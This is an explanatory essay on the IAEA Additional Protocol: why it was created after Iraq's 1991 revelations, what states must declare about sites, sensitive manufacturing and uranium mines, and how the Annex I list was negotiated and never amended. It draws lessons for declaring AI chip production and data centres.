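# Declaring nuclear manufacturing, uranium mines and site buildings under the IAEA Additional Protocol, and what this implies for AI chips and data centres

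## What the IAEA could see before the Additional Protocol, and what the Protocol added

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. For most of the Cold War, safeguards resembled an audit. Governments declared their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors went to the declared places and counted it. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state adds to its basic safeguards agreement, extends the state's reporting duty to industry that handles little or no nuclear material. A state with a full Protocol must tell the IAEA about workshops that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, about its uranium mines and ore-processing plants, and about every building on its nuclear sites. Requiring governments to declare AI chip factories and data centres to an international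 body would be similar, and states and the IAEA have nearly thirty years of practice with the Protocol.

### The fuel cycle, and where the counting starts

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. Most ore is well under one per cent uranium. A concentration plant, usually close to the mine, crushes the ore, leaches out the uranium and dries it to a powder called uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake. A conversion plant then purifies the concentrate and turns uranium bound for enrichment into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. It makes an oxide or a metal for reactors that run on natural uranium.

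Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, usually with gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins a thin-walled cylinder, called the rotor, so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Most power reactors need 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapon designers want around 90%. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year.

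A state can also get bomb material from a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, and a reprocessing plant can dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. A reactor can also turn the metal thorium into uranium-233, which works in a weapon too.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, accepting safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) says the Agency has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of this material. The state keeps accounts of the material and reports changes, and inspectors check the accounts against the material itself.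 They focus mainly on amounts near a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which the Agency cannot rule out that one bomb could be made. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235.

Under paragraph 34(c) of the standard agreement, however, full accounting begins only at the starting point of safeguards, the stage at which uranium is pure enough, and in the right chemical form, to be made into fuel or enriched. Traditionally, uranium reached that point at the end of the conversion process. Before then, a state had to report certain exports and imports, but not the uranium it mined and milled at home.

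Much of what a weapons programme needs therefore lay outside the safeguards system, and a state did not have to hide it. Uranium mining came before the point where safeguards started. A workshop making centrifuge rotors held steel, aluminium or carbon fibre, and an agreement about nuclear material gave the Agency no right to be told about it. If the state reported no nuclear material in a building next to a safeguarded reactor, inspectors had no routine way to find out whether it was a canteen or a laboratory.

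### Iraq, 1991

Iraq was a member of the NPT, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and received inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large nuclear weapons programme there. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, reports that Iraq had experimented with three ways of enriching uranium: gas centrifuges, a chemical process, and calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets. None had yet produced weapons-usable uranium. Iraqi scientists had also separated small amounts of plutonium at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre, and planned to take highly enriched uranium from a safeguarded research reactor for a "crash program".

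Pre-war estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years away from having enough material for a bomb. David Kay of the IAEA later told the US Senate that the true figure had been 12 to 18 months.

Part of this work went on close to a reactor that the Agency was inspecting. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a history by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues for Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, also notes that Iraq had used buildings adjacent to inspected ones. It puts most of the blame on the design of the system. The standard agreement in effect confined inspectors to particular points inside declared facilities and told them little about the rest of the country.

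Secretly enriching uranium or separating plutonium already violated Iraq's safeguards agreement, but Iraq could lawfully make calutron and centrifuge parts without declaring the factory, as long as no uranium was used there. Rosenthal and colleagues list fuel cycle work without nuclear material among the gaps that Iraq exposed, alongside access, imports, late notice of construction, and uranium that had not reached the starting point of safeguards.

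The Agency had one stronger tool, the special inspection, which could in principle reach undeclared places, but according to Hirsch it had hardly ever been used. Hirsch also argues that under the later Protocol the Agency could have entered the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha "had the agency suspected" what was in them. That condition matters because almost nobody suspected how far Iraq had got. For a case like Tuwaitha, it probably matters more that the state now has to put each building on a map and give its use, and that inspectors may go to any place on the site without suspecting anything first. A state can still lie in its declaration, but it then has to commit to a false account that a visit might test.

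### From Iraq to the model text

The Agency first used its existing powers to strengthen safeguards. From 1992 its Board of Governors (now 35 states) reaffirmed that safeguards should establish that a state's declarations were both correct and complete. The Board also required states to submit design information on new plants earlier, and in 1993 it adopted a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear equipment.

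The hard part was verifying that a country had declared everything. An inspector can confirm a declared stock by measuring it, but to show that a country holds no undeclared stock, the IAEA needs to know about everything that could produce one. In December 1993 the IAEA's staff presented a programme to work out the technical, legal and financial requirements for doing this. It was named Programme 93+2 because its proposals were due early in 1995.

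The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) reports that the staff divided the proposed measures into two parts in June 1995. Part 1 held those that, in the staff's view, the Agency could carry out under existing agreements, such as environmental sampling inside declared plants, where inspectors collect traces and a laboratory looks for signs of undeclared work. By the end of June 1997, inspectors had collected baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) in 26 states. Part 2 held the measures for which the staff believed the Agency needed new legal authority, and the Protocol grew out of these.

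Two discussion drafts and a formal text followed between December 1995 and June 1996. On 14 June 1996 the Board set up a committee open to all member states, known as Committee 24, to turn the staff's text into one governments would sign. Representatives of 61 states came to its first session in July. In October the committee produced a rolling text that gave the competing wordings wherever delegations disagreed, and by the end of January 1997 it had reached consensus on most of the language. The committee finished on 4 April, and the Board approved the model text at a special session on 15 May 1997.

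Ten months is quick for a treaty text this broad. States argued mostly about industry, and wanted strict confidentiality and as little burden on firms as possible. Hirsch reports that Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, all with large civilian nuclear industries, resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft, because it would not apply to the United States. President Clinton ended the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures at home as fully as US obligations under the NPT allowed.

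Rosenthal and colleagues agree that the Board could not have approved the model unless the nuclear-weapon states had accepted some of it themselves. They also rank US leadership first among the reasons for success, but that ranking deserves slightly less weight because the US Department of Energy paid for their study. The worry about competitors is easy to believe, since a German centrifuge maker had little reason to welcome a reporting duty that its American rivals did not face.

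The Protocol requires little of manufacturers because the negotiators had to compromise to reach agreement. It covers manufacturing through a fixed list of 15 activities, Annex I, over which the negotiators bargained hard, and for each location the state reports only a "scale of operations".

### What a state must declare, and when

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) lists what a state must declare, and Article 3 sets the deadlines. In the table, "180 days" runs from the Protocol's entry into force, and bold type marks the declarations on sites, manufacturing and mines.

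| Article | Subject | First due | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Fuel cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, authorises or controls | 180 days | 15 May each year |
| 2.a.(ii) | Operating data from places that use nuclear material | By agreement | By agreement |
| **2.a.(iii)** | **Sites: each building, its use and, if not obvious, its contents, with a map** | **180 days** | **15 May each year** |
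| **2.a.(iv)** | **Manufacturing: scale of operations at each location engaged in Annex I activities** | **180 days** | **15 May each year** |
| **2.a.(v)** | **Mines and concentration plants: location, operational status, estimated annual capacity, and national output** | **180 days** | **15 May each year** |
| 2.a.(vi)(a) | Larger stocks of uranium and thorium that have not reached the starting point | 180 days | 15 May each year |
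| 2.a.(vi)(b), (c) | Larger exports and imports of such material for non-nuclear purposes | 15 May, for the previous year | 15 May each year |
| 2.a.(vii) | Nuclear material exempt from safeguards | 180 days | 15 May each year |
| 2.a.(viii) | Certain waste that is no longer under safeguards | 180 days before further processing | 15 May, for changes of location |
| 2.a.(ix)(a) | Exports of equipment and non-nuclear material on a second list, Annex II | Within 60 days of the end of the quarter | Every quarter |
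| 2.a.(ix)(b) | Importing state's confirmation of such a shipment | Within 60 days of a request | None |
| 2.a.(x) | Approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | 180 days | 15 May each year |
| 2.b.(i) | Research outside state control on enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste | 180 days | 15 May each year |
| 2.b.(ii) | Activities outside a site that the Agency thinks may serve the site | On request | None |

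A site is the area around a nuclear facility, and the state draws the boundary. The smaller category of "location outside facilities" covers places such as university laboratories that customarily use one effective kilogram of nuclear material or less. The effective kilogram is a unit that weights material by its potential for weapons. For both entries under 2.b, the state must only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information, because the people concerned may not be under the government's control.

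States declare less detail about activities further from safeguarded material. They describe every building on a site, where a hidden laboratory would be most convenient. For mines, they declare the capacity of each one but only a national total for output, though they must give a single mine's output on request. The Protocol explicitly does not require detailed material accounting for mines. Manufacturers, which may never have handled uranium, are subject to the least detailed requirements. Hirsch interprets this as a deliberate way to protect commercial secrets and spare firms paperwork. The Agency's access rights also vary by declaration, and it must not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

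The first declaration takes the most work. Hirsch notes that a country with many private suppliers may need new laws and regulations before it can collect the information, while a country with no nuclear industry can move fast. The British Protocol, which has the same deadline, entered into force on 31 December 2020, so Britain's first declaration was due by 29 June 2021. The next one, covering the calendar year 2021, was due by 15 May 2022.

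If nothing has changed during the year, the state must declare that too. A government that leaves out a new workshop has therefore made a false statement. Without this requirement, it could claim to have overlooked a form.

Because states declare manufacturing only once a year, a workshop that starts making rotor tubes on 1 January 2026 need not appear in any declaration until 15 May 2027, sixteen and a half months later. If the workshop exports its tubes, the state must report each shipment within sixty days of the end of the quarter, so at most about five months after the shipment. A lag of a year or so is a real weakness for centrifuge workshops, and the Agency has to make up for it with other information. The lag probably does little harm for uranium mines, which take years to open and are hard to hide.

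### Who has to declare

No state has to sign a Protocol. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements of some kind in force, and 144 of them also had Protocols in force. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, which makes 146 by mid-2026.

Even after a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA must evaluate it before it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful activities. As of June 2026, according to the same statement, the IAEA had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

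The total is a poor measure of how much industry the declarations cover, because many of the states that joined recently have almost none. The states still outside matter more. In March 2009 Rosenthal and colleagues counted six NPT members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and no Protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico joined in 2011. Algeria signed in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows no entry into force, and it does not list Argentina. Brazil is also still outside. Argentina and Brazil have both built enrichment plants, and a joint agency inspects their nuclear material, so they are outside the Protocol more by choice than because they are far removed from safeguards.

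Iran once applied a Protocol but later suspended it. Syria has none, and in September 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6(c)* (2026) urged it to conclude one without delay. A nuclear deal that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed in 2026 would retain the limits of the older system. It would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Those inspections would not cover a rotor workshop or an undeclared laboratory elsewhere.

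Nuclear-armed states can choose which of the Protocol's measures to accept. The foreword to the model text says that a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept every measure if it concludes a Protocol. The five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) choose the measures they think would help the Protocol's aims, and other states may accept as much as they are prepared to. This makes some sense, because the NPT does not forbid the five to have weapons. The Agency therefore has no secret bomb programme to look for on their territory, and their declarations are useful mainly for what they show about nuclear work in other countries. All five have Protocols in force, and so does India, but NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that all six differ significantly from the model.

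The United States went furthest. Rosenthal and colleagues record that it accepted all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to links with states without nuclear weapons. The American text lets Washington exclude activities of direct national security significance, and the places and information connected to them. Apart from this national security exclusion, it includes the declarations on civilian site buildings, Annex I manufacturing and mines, whether or not a foreign customer is involved.

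The United Kingdom accepted narrower obligations. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2024) requires it to declare Annex I manufacturing only where this involves "links with fuel cycle operations" in a state without nuclear weapons. A mine or concentration plant must be declared only if it produces for such a state, and even then the British text omits the estimate of annual capacity that the Model Additional Protocol requires. It also omits the building-by-building description of sites. The United Kingdom therefore does not have to declare a British firm that makes centrifuge parts purely for British use, whereas Japan would have to declare an identical firm.

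India accepted even less, according to the draft protocol that went to the Board, set out in the IAEA's *The Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements and of Additional Protocols* (2009). India reports larger exports of uranium and thorium that have not reached the starting point of safeguards, and exports of listed nuclear equipment and material. It declares no manufacturing, mines or site buildings, and inspectors gain no new access. It will apply the model protocol's routine clause on clarifying reports only in connection with states that have accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The Agency therefore can see no more of an Indian workshop that makes centrifuge rotors for the home market than it could of an Iraqi one in 1990.

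## How the list of declarable manufacturing was chosen, and why it has not changed

Annex I is what remains of a much broader plan. In January 1992, less than a year after the Gulf War, the IAEA's staff proposed that every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement should report its exports, imports, domestic production and existing stock of sensitive nuclear equipment, with production and stock listed by location. Inspectors would check that exported items had arrived, and that the buyer had installed them and was still using them as declared. Governments did not agree to this plan, under which the Agency would have accounted for centrifuges much as it accounts for uranium.

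Rosenthal and colleagues record that member states disagreed about the equipment proposal at the Board's meeting in February 1992. Russia thought the reports would help to expose undeclared work but opposed physical checks on equipment. Canada opposed reporting production, and the United States opposed reporting either production or stocks. Japan rejected the whole proposal because it went beyond the standard safeguards agreement and would require significant changes to national law. India pointed out that it would be hard to get the information from commercial manufacturers. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked what member states were prepared to accept in exchange for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small. By May the staff had dropped production and stocks from the proposal, and by February 1993 only its voluntary scheme for reporting exports remained.

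Domestic manufacture came back into consideration in November 1993, when the staff put it among the measures that Programme 93+2 would study. A draft declaration of February 1995 included "domestic manufacturers, where known" of major nuclear equipment and materials, and in May the staff placed this among the measures that needed new legal authority. Brazil then objected that one Brazilian installation bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies that also did plenty of non-nuclear work, and that all of them would be open to inspection if the Agency could visit every declared location. The staff replied that they did not expect to ask for access to such premises. Rosenthal and colleagues are uneasy about this, because the staff had once said much the same about special inspections, a power that the Agency then hardly used.

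Brazil's example also suggests why a general duty to declare nuclear suppliers would have been a poor idea. Most of the hundred firms presumably sold pumps, cables and valves that any chemical plant might buy. Declaring all of them would have done little to show whether Brazil could build a secret enrichment plant, so the staff needed a short list of products that mattered.

### Choosing the items

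The staff took the list from the IAEA's physical model, which Programme 93+2 was still building. The model describes every known route from ore to weapons-usable material and the signs each step leaves. When the staff showed the Board a chart of the routes in 1994, India's delegate said it "looked very impressive" but warned that the Agency might misuse intelligence from outside sources. France's delegate worried that collecting data and feeding it into computers "would become an end rather than a means".

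The model covered building the weapon itself as well as producing nuclear material, but the list left out weapon-building. The United States had wanted states to declare some dual-use work (work with both nuclear and ordinary applications), such as advanced laser research and the testing of high explosives. It argued that secret programmes could most easily grow up around these technologies. Belgium had already warned in 1992 that drawing up and maintaining a dual-use list would take highly qualified specialists. By May 1995 the staff had removed the passages on weapon-building from their proposals. The list they sent to governments a year later covered only equipment and materials directly related to reactors, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing.

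Richard Hooper, then director of the IAEA's Division of Concepts and Planning, explained to Committee 24 in January 1997 how the list was chosen. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, quotes the official record. Hooper said the aim had been to list all known processes by which a state could obtain nuclear material and to identify indicators that each process existed. He said some indicators were "necessary and sufficient conditions" for the presence of a process that produces nuclear material, while others only suggested one.

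Almost everything on the list fails this test if it is taken literally. A centrifuge plant needs rotor tubes, but a workshop can make them for years without anyone enriching any uranium. Zirconium tubes, which hold the fuel in most power reactors, are not even necessary, because some reactors use steel. But few people make the listed items for anything other than nuclear work. An inspector who finds a rotor workshop can be fairly sure what the rotors are for, which would not be true of a lathe factory and its lathes. In practice, then, the test sorts items by how specific they are to nuclear work. This seems a sensible criterion for a declaration, because it limits both the number of firms that must report and the number of false alarms.

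Annex I also leaves out the machines used to make the products it lists. Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, note that workshops typically make rotor tubes on flow-forming or filament-winding machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common export controls, treats both types of machine as dual-use. A firm that has such machines declares nothing under Annex I until it starts making rotor tubes.

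### From sixteen items to fifteen

Committee 24 started from the staff's Draft 3 of May 1996, which had 16 items. The chairman circulated Draft 4 after the July and October sessions. In January 1997 Canada proposed a replacement list that it had worked out in informal consultations, and that list became the final text with small changes.

| Item | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Canada's list | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
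| Seven kinds of enrichment equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zirconium tubes, heavy water, nuclear-grade graphite, control rods, flasks for spent fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enriched lithium | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tritium | Yes | Recovery plants only | No | No |
| Beryllium and boron-10 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Machines for chopping spent fuel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criticality-safe tanks and hot cells | No | No | Yes | Yes |
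| Number of entries | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The additions filled a gap in the coverage of reprocessing. Draft 3 had seven entries for enrichment but almost nothing for reprocessing apart from the flasks that carry spent fuel, although Iraq had tried both. Austria proposed adding the chopping machines, which cut up spent fuel before a plant dissolves it, and the United States proposed the hot cells. Criticality-safe tanks are shaped so that the plutonium or uranium dissolved in them cannot start a chain reaction.

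Canada's list also ended a dispute about enrichment equipment. The United States wanted the entries to cover equipment for enriching light isotopes if a state could adapt it to uranium. Germany replied that governments could not be expected to recognise every non-nuclear technology that someone might adapt. Draft 4 printed both wordings in brackets: equipment "capable of" enriching nuclear material and equipment "for" enriching it. Canada replaced both with a reference to the definitions in Annex II, which was closer to Germany's position than to that of the United States because most of those definitions cover equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use.

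Maintenance was also dropped early on. Draft 3 would have made states declare the maintenance of several items as well as their manufacture, and Argentina, Egypt, Germany and Spain asked the committee to delete maintenance. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the staff's two good arguments for keeping it. First, a state that bought sensitive equipment abroad and made none would still have to maintain the equipment if it used it. Second, workers recover enriched uranium from calutrons during maintenance, in amounts that add significantly to the plant's output.

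The chairman nevertheless removed maintenance from Draft 4, keeping only the decontamination of spent fuel flasks. Decontamination was also dropped when the staff conceded that the plants were nearly always on nuclear sites, where states would have to describe them anyway. Leaving out maintenance probably matters little, because a calutron hall with uranium in it is a nuclear facility that the state must declare under its basic agreement, and a government that hides the hall will not declare the people who service it. The remaining gap is a maintenance workshop away from any declared location in a country that makes none of the equipment, and the committee thought such cases would be rare or non-existent.

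### Beryllium, boron-10 and tritium

The biggest argument was over three materials that Canada's list left out. Beryllium reflects neutrons back into a reactor core. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons, so manufacturers use it in control rods and in equipment that prevents accidental chain reactions. Weapon designers add tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to fission bombs to increase their yield, a technique called boosting, and also use it in thermonuclear weapons. All three materials have civilian uses.

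Greece, Sweden, Austria and Finland wanted beryllium on the list as a sign of a state's manufacturing abilities, and because a research reactor with a beryllium reflector can produce strategic materials faster. Algeria, Japan, the United States and the IAEA's staff answered that other materials, including plain water, could serve as a reflector. Since a state could do without beryllium, a declaration about it would reveal little. Delegations were similarly divided over boron-10.

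Tritium was harder to agree on. Japan had argued in October that tritium and enriched lithium mattered only for hydrogen bombs, and that since nobody could build a hydrogen bomb without an atomic bomb, safeguards that prevented the atomic bomb were enough. This is a weak argument, because the declarations exist in case the other safeguards fail. It also overlooks boosted atomic bombs, which use tritium. Australia, Algeria, New Zealand and Austria pointed out that a reasonably competent state could build one at its first attempt. Japan, Canada and France still insisted on leaving tritium out.

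Hooper applied the test to each material. He considered beryllium merely suggestive. Boron-10 mattered more for safeguards, but its presence did not necessarily imply anything other than peaceful work. Tritium's existence, however, "in itself, indicated the presence of nuclear material somewhere". This is because tritium rarely occurs in nature and, realistically, comes only from reactors. Rosenthal and colleagues summarise these remarks as a strong case for including all three materials. That summary does not fit well with their own account, which also lists the staff among the opponents of beryllium, and the remarks Mayhew quotes make a clear case only for tritium.

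The chairman left tritium, beryllium and boron-10 out of Draft 5 for lack of support, and the staff accepted this. In a statement for the record, he strongly encouraged states to keep in mind the value of reporting on such items voluntarily. The statement was not binding, and no delegation objected to it. By Hooper's test, the committee was right to leave out beryllium and boron-10, and tritium was the only serious loss. The opponents of including tritium still had a case, because the reactor that makes it is already under safeguards if the state has declared the reactor. A tritium declaration would therefore mostly add information about weapons ambitions, which the list did not otherwise cover.

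### "For nuclear reactor use"

Canada's list originally limited two entries, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, to material "for nuclear reactor use". Both slow down neutrons, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Such reactors are a well-known source of weapons-grade plutonium.

Australia, Austria, Greece and France objected that the phrase would produce a perverse result. A country with a heavy water plant would have to declare it if the country also had a CANDU, a Canadian type of reactor that uses heavy water. Without such a reactor, the country could say that its heavy water had no nuclear use and declare nothing, even though inspectors would then have more reason to ask questions. Germany, Sweden, the United States and Mexico wanted to keep the phrase.

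The committee deleted it from Annex I but kept the cross-references to Annex II, where the definitions contain nearly the same words. Australia then stated its understanding that the Agency would seek information on heavy water and graphite made for any purpose, and the United States and Britain agreed. Germany replied that in seeking consensus it was sometimes helpful not to be very explicit. The resulting text could satisfy all the delegates, but a government that wants to leave out a heavy water plant still has an argument for doing so. Australia's reading explains much better why the entry is there.

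### How production figures became "scale of operations"

Draft 3 required states to declare each factory's identity, location, status, current annual production and approximate annual capacity. In October 1996 Brazil asked for the production and capacity figures to be removed, arguing that they were sensitive and that a state should have the right to withhold them. Belgium said that capacity was important for safeguards, but that firms would be reluctant to release their actual production because of what it might tell competitors. The staff replied that the draft was already a compromise, and that they wanted to make sure a country used its capacity only for its declared programme.

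In January 1997 Switzerland suggested replacing the whole requirement with "a general profile" of the state's nuclear industry. The United States defended the figures, arguing that if a factory could make far more than it said it was making, the gap might point to undeclared work. Germany replied that order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough to see such a gap, without production statistics.

Suppose a workshop has the machines to make 10,000 rotor tubes a year and reports making 1,000. Inspectors would want to know what the rest of the capacity was for, and they could see the gap as well from Germany's rough estimates as from exact figures. If the workshop reports 8,000, the remaining capacity of 2,000 tubes could still supply a small secret enrichment plant, and a rough estimate would hide it. Germany was therefore right only about crude cheating. But a government that cheats carefully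 would also understate the workshop's capacity, and inspectors could catch that only by seeing the machines or learning about them from someone else. Exact figures would have been useful mainly for checking against other evidence.

The chairman's Draft 5 reduced all this to "a description of the scale of operations for each location". The delegations accepted the phrase without discussing what it meant. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, they agreed only that the data did not have to be precise.

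Delegates' fears about secrets also produced Article 15, on confidentiality. The staff's first two drafts had no such article, and Draft 3 had a single sentence on the subject. Japan complained in July 1996 that this sentence provided no mechanism, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to oversee the rules.

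The more modest final article requires the Agency to maintain a "stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets from disclosure. The regime must include rules for handling information, staff employment conditions and procedures for breaches. The Board approves it and reviews it periodically. The detailed rules stay outside the Protocol so that the Agency can update them without renegotiating it.

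Confidentiality rules only partly eased the industrial countries' worries. Draft 4 already contained most of Article 15, the confidentiality article, but in January Brazil still asked for the production figures to be removed. Brazil had also argued for handing over less information because states could hardly prosecute an inspector who disclosed it after leaving the Agency. Rosenthal and colleagues know of no case in which the Agency broke its older and shorter duty of confidentiality. Governments seem to have feared future leaks, and withholding the figures was the surest protection.

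### An amendment procedure that nobody uses

The negotiators expected the list to go out of date. Under Article 16.b, the Board may amend both annexes on the advice of an "open-ended working group of experts" that it sets up. "Open-ended" means that any IAEA member state may take part, even if it is not on the Board. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it.

The staff first proposed that the Board alone decide on amendments. Spain, Mexico, Brazil and Turkey wanted the General Conference, where all member states sit, to approve them too, partly because a country without a seat on the Board would otherwise have no say. Egypt, Syria and the Czech Republic wanted each state to consent before a change applied to it, and Finland suggested a 90-day period in which a state could opt out.

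The objection to requiring each state's consent was that it would be slow and would leave different countries with different lists. A workshop might then be declarable in Japan but not in South Korea, and the Agency could no longer compare the two countries' declarations entry by entry. The staff added that technical agreements increasingly allowed changes without every party's consent. Belgium, which had refused a list that the Board could change alone, proposed the expert group to give everyone a voice while still avoiding an "à la carte" protocol.

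No single state therefore has a formal veto, but a determined minority has ample opportunity to delay a decision. The committee agreed that the expert group would follow the Board's established practice, and the Board usually seeks consensus before it votes. The committee also rejected the idea of IAEA staff picking the experts, so each interested government sends its own.

Neither annex had changed in 26 years, according to *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), a summary of an expert panel. Mayhew found in March 2022 that the Board had never used Article 16.b to amend them, and Goodman and Stern reported in 2023 that nobody had formally proposed an amendment. Over those 26 years, the Nuclear Suppliers Group repeatedly revised the export control list from which Annex II comes. It added ten entries, including equipment for making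 uranium tetrachloride, the feed material for calutrons, in 2000 and special valves for centrifuge plants in 2007. An easy amendment procedure may therefore not keep a similar list for AI chips current, especially since chips change much faster than centrifuges.

The closest anyone has come to an update was in Committee 25, an advisory committee that the Board set up in 2005 for two years to look for further ways to strengthen safeguards. In 2006 the IAEA's staff suggested to the committee that the Board set up an expert group under Article 16.b. The committee met six times and did not agree on a single recommendation. Mayhew writes that observers largely saw it as a political body rather than a technical one, and the annexes were one item on a long and contentious agenda, so its failure is only moderate evidence about Article 16.b.

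Sevini and colleagues identify a more ordinary obstacle, which is that the IAEA's staff and its member states would each like the other to act first. Some governments may also fear having to change their own laws. That fear is reasonable, because a parliament that has written the fifteen activities into a statute would have four months to amend it. The panel suggests starting with informal talks between the staff and a few countries that have the technology, gradually including more countries, and invoking Article 16 only near the end, once support is clear.

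### What an update might add

Mayhew looked for gaps with Hooper's test in mind, giving priority to items that are needed in a process for making nuclear material or that show such material exists. The British Foreign Office funded the study, which proposes three subjects for Annex I.

Accelerator-driven systems are reactors whose core cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A particle accelerator supplies the missing neutrons, which can also produce plutonium from uranium. Mayhew cites a 1998 American analysis that estimated the possible output at two kilograms of plutonium a year, depending on the design, and a 2013 Swedish report that estimated it at three to four. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so one system would take roughly two to four years to produce that much. Mayhew argues that a system might stand outside any declared nuclear site, where the Agency would not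 know to look.

The argument is weaker than it first appears, because a working system of this kind contains uranium, thorium or plutonium, which the state must already declare. Mayhew's alternative suggestion, a declaration from the manufacturers of the neutron sources, is more useful because it would cover the equipment before any uranium arrives, as the entry on rotor tubes does.

Tritium has the best claim of the three. Some of the reactors that make it can also make plutonium, so a state could claim to be producing tritium while it made plutonium. Trade data are little help, because as of 2022 tritium had no customs code of its own. Demand is also likely to grow with fusion research. DEMO, a planned demonstration fusion plant, would need about 300 grams a day. Under Mayhew's proposal, the duty to declare would fall on plants that specialise in extracting tritium from irradiated material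 or heavy water, or else on firms that make the lithium-6 targets from which reactors produce it. There are few such places, whereas declaring every reactor able to make tritium would be impractical. The IAEA's staff wanted tritium in the first draft that Committee 24 considered.

The third proposal covers breeding blankets, layers around a reactor core that absorb neutrons and produce new material. In a fission reactor, the blanket contains uranium, which is already under safeguards. The blankets planned for fusion plants contain lithium and produce tritium, neither of which is nuclear material. Mayhew proposes declaring them because they would show a state's growing technical ability, and because a state could acquire tritium under the guise of fusion experiments. By Hooper's test, a fusion blanket is at most suggestive. For now, most declarations under this entry would come from fusion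 laboratories, but the entry could become more valuable if countries start building many fusion plants.

### The case for leaving the list alone

None of the three proposals is based on a known case of a state exploiting the gap, and the core of Annex I is still relevant. A state that wants highly enriched uranium is still most likely to build centrifuges, and a state that wants plutonium still needs a reactor and a way to reprocess the fuel. The Agency also has other ways to learn about new technology. It can ask a state to amplify or clarify its declarations, and Goodman and Stern describe how its analysts compare them with trade data and open sources.

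Reopening the list would be risky, because governments that disliked the entries in 1997 could try to narrow them, and countries still outside the Protocol, such as Brazil and Argentina, would gain another reason to wait. Each new entry also requires a ministry to find and question firms that may never have thought of themselves as part of the nuclear industry. Reopening the list is probably worthwhile for tritium but hardly seems so for breeding blankets.

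The case for updating old technical limits is stronger than the case for adding any new activity. Most entries in Annex I take their definitions from Annex II, so old limits in Annex II carry over to Annex I. Annex II describes centrifuge rotor tubes as having a diameter between 75 and 400 millimetres, which Mayhew says reflected the designs of the 1990s. Read literally, this definition does not require a workshop that makes wider rotors to declare them. Correcting it would not require a new category of firm to report or an argument about dual-use materials, but the Board would still have to use Article 16.b for the first time.

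## What a manufacturing declaration contains

Annex I lists fifteen kinds of manufacturing and construction. Seven are for enriching uranium, and the others supply reactors or the plants that recover plutonium from spent fuel. The table is based on the text of the annex, *List of Activities Referred to in Article 2.a.(iv)*, and on the definitions in Annex II.

| Group | Product | What it does | Why it is a choke point |
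|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Centrifuge rotor tubes, or complete centrifuges | Spin uranium hexafluoride so that the isotopes drift apart | The tube has to survive enormous stress |
| | Diffusion barriers | Let lighter gas molecules through slightly faster | All the separation happens in pores 10 to 100 nanometres wide |
| | Laser-based systems | Excite uranium-235 and leave uranium-238 alone | The two isotopes absorb almost the same colours of light |
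| | Electromagnetic separators (calutrons) | Bend beams of uranium ions so that the isotopes land in different pockets | The ion source must supply a beam of 50 milliamperes or more |
| | Columns and extraction equipment | Exploit tiny chemical differences between the isotopes | The process takes thousands of stages, in concentrated hydrochloric acid |
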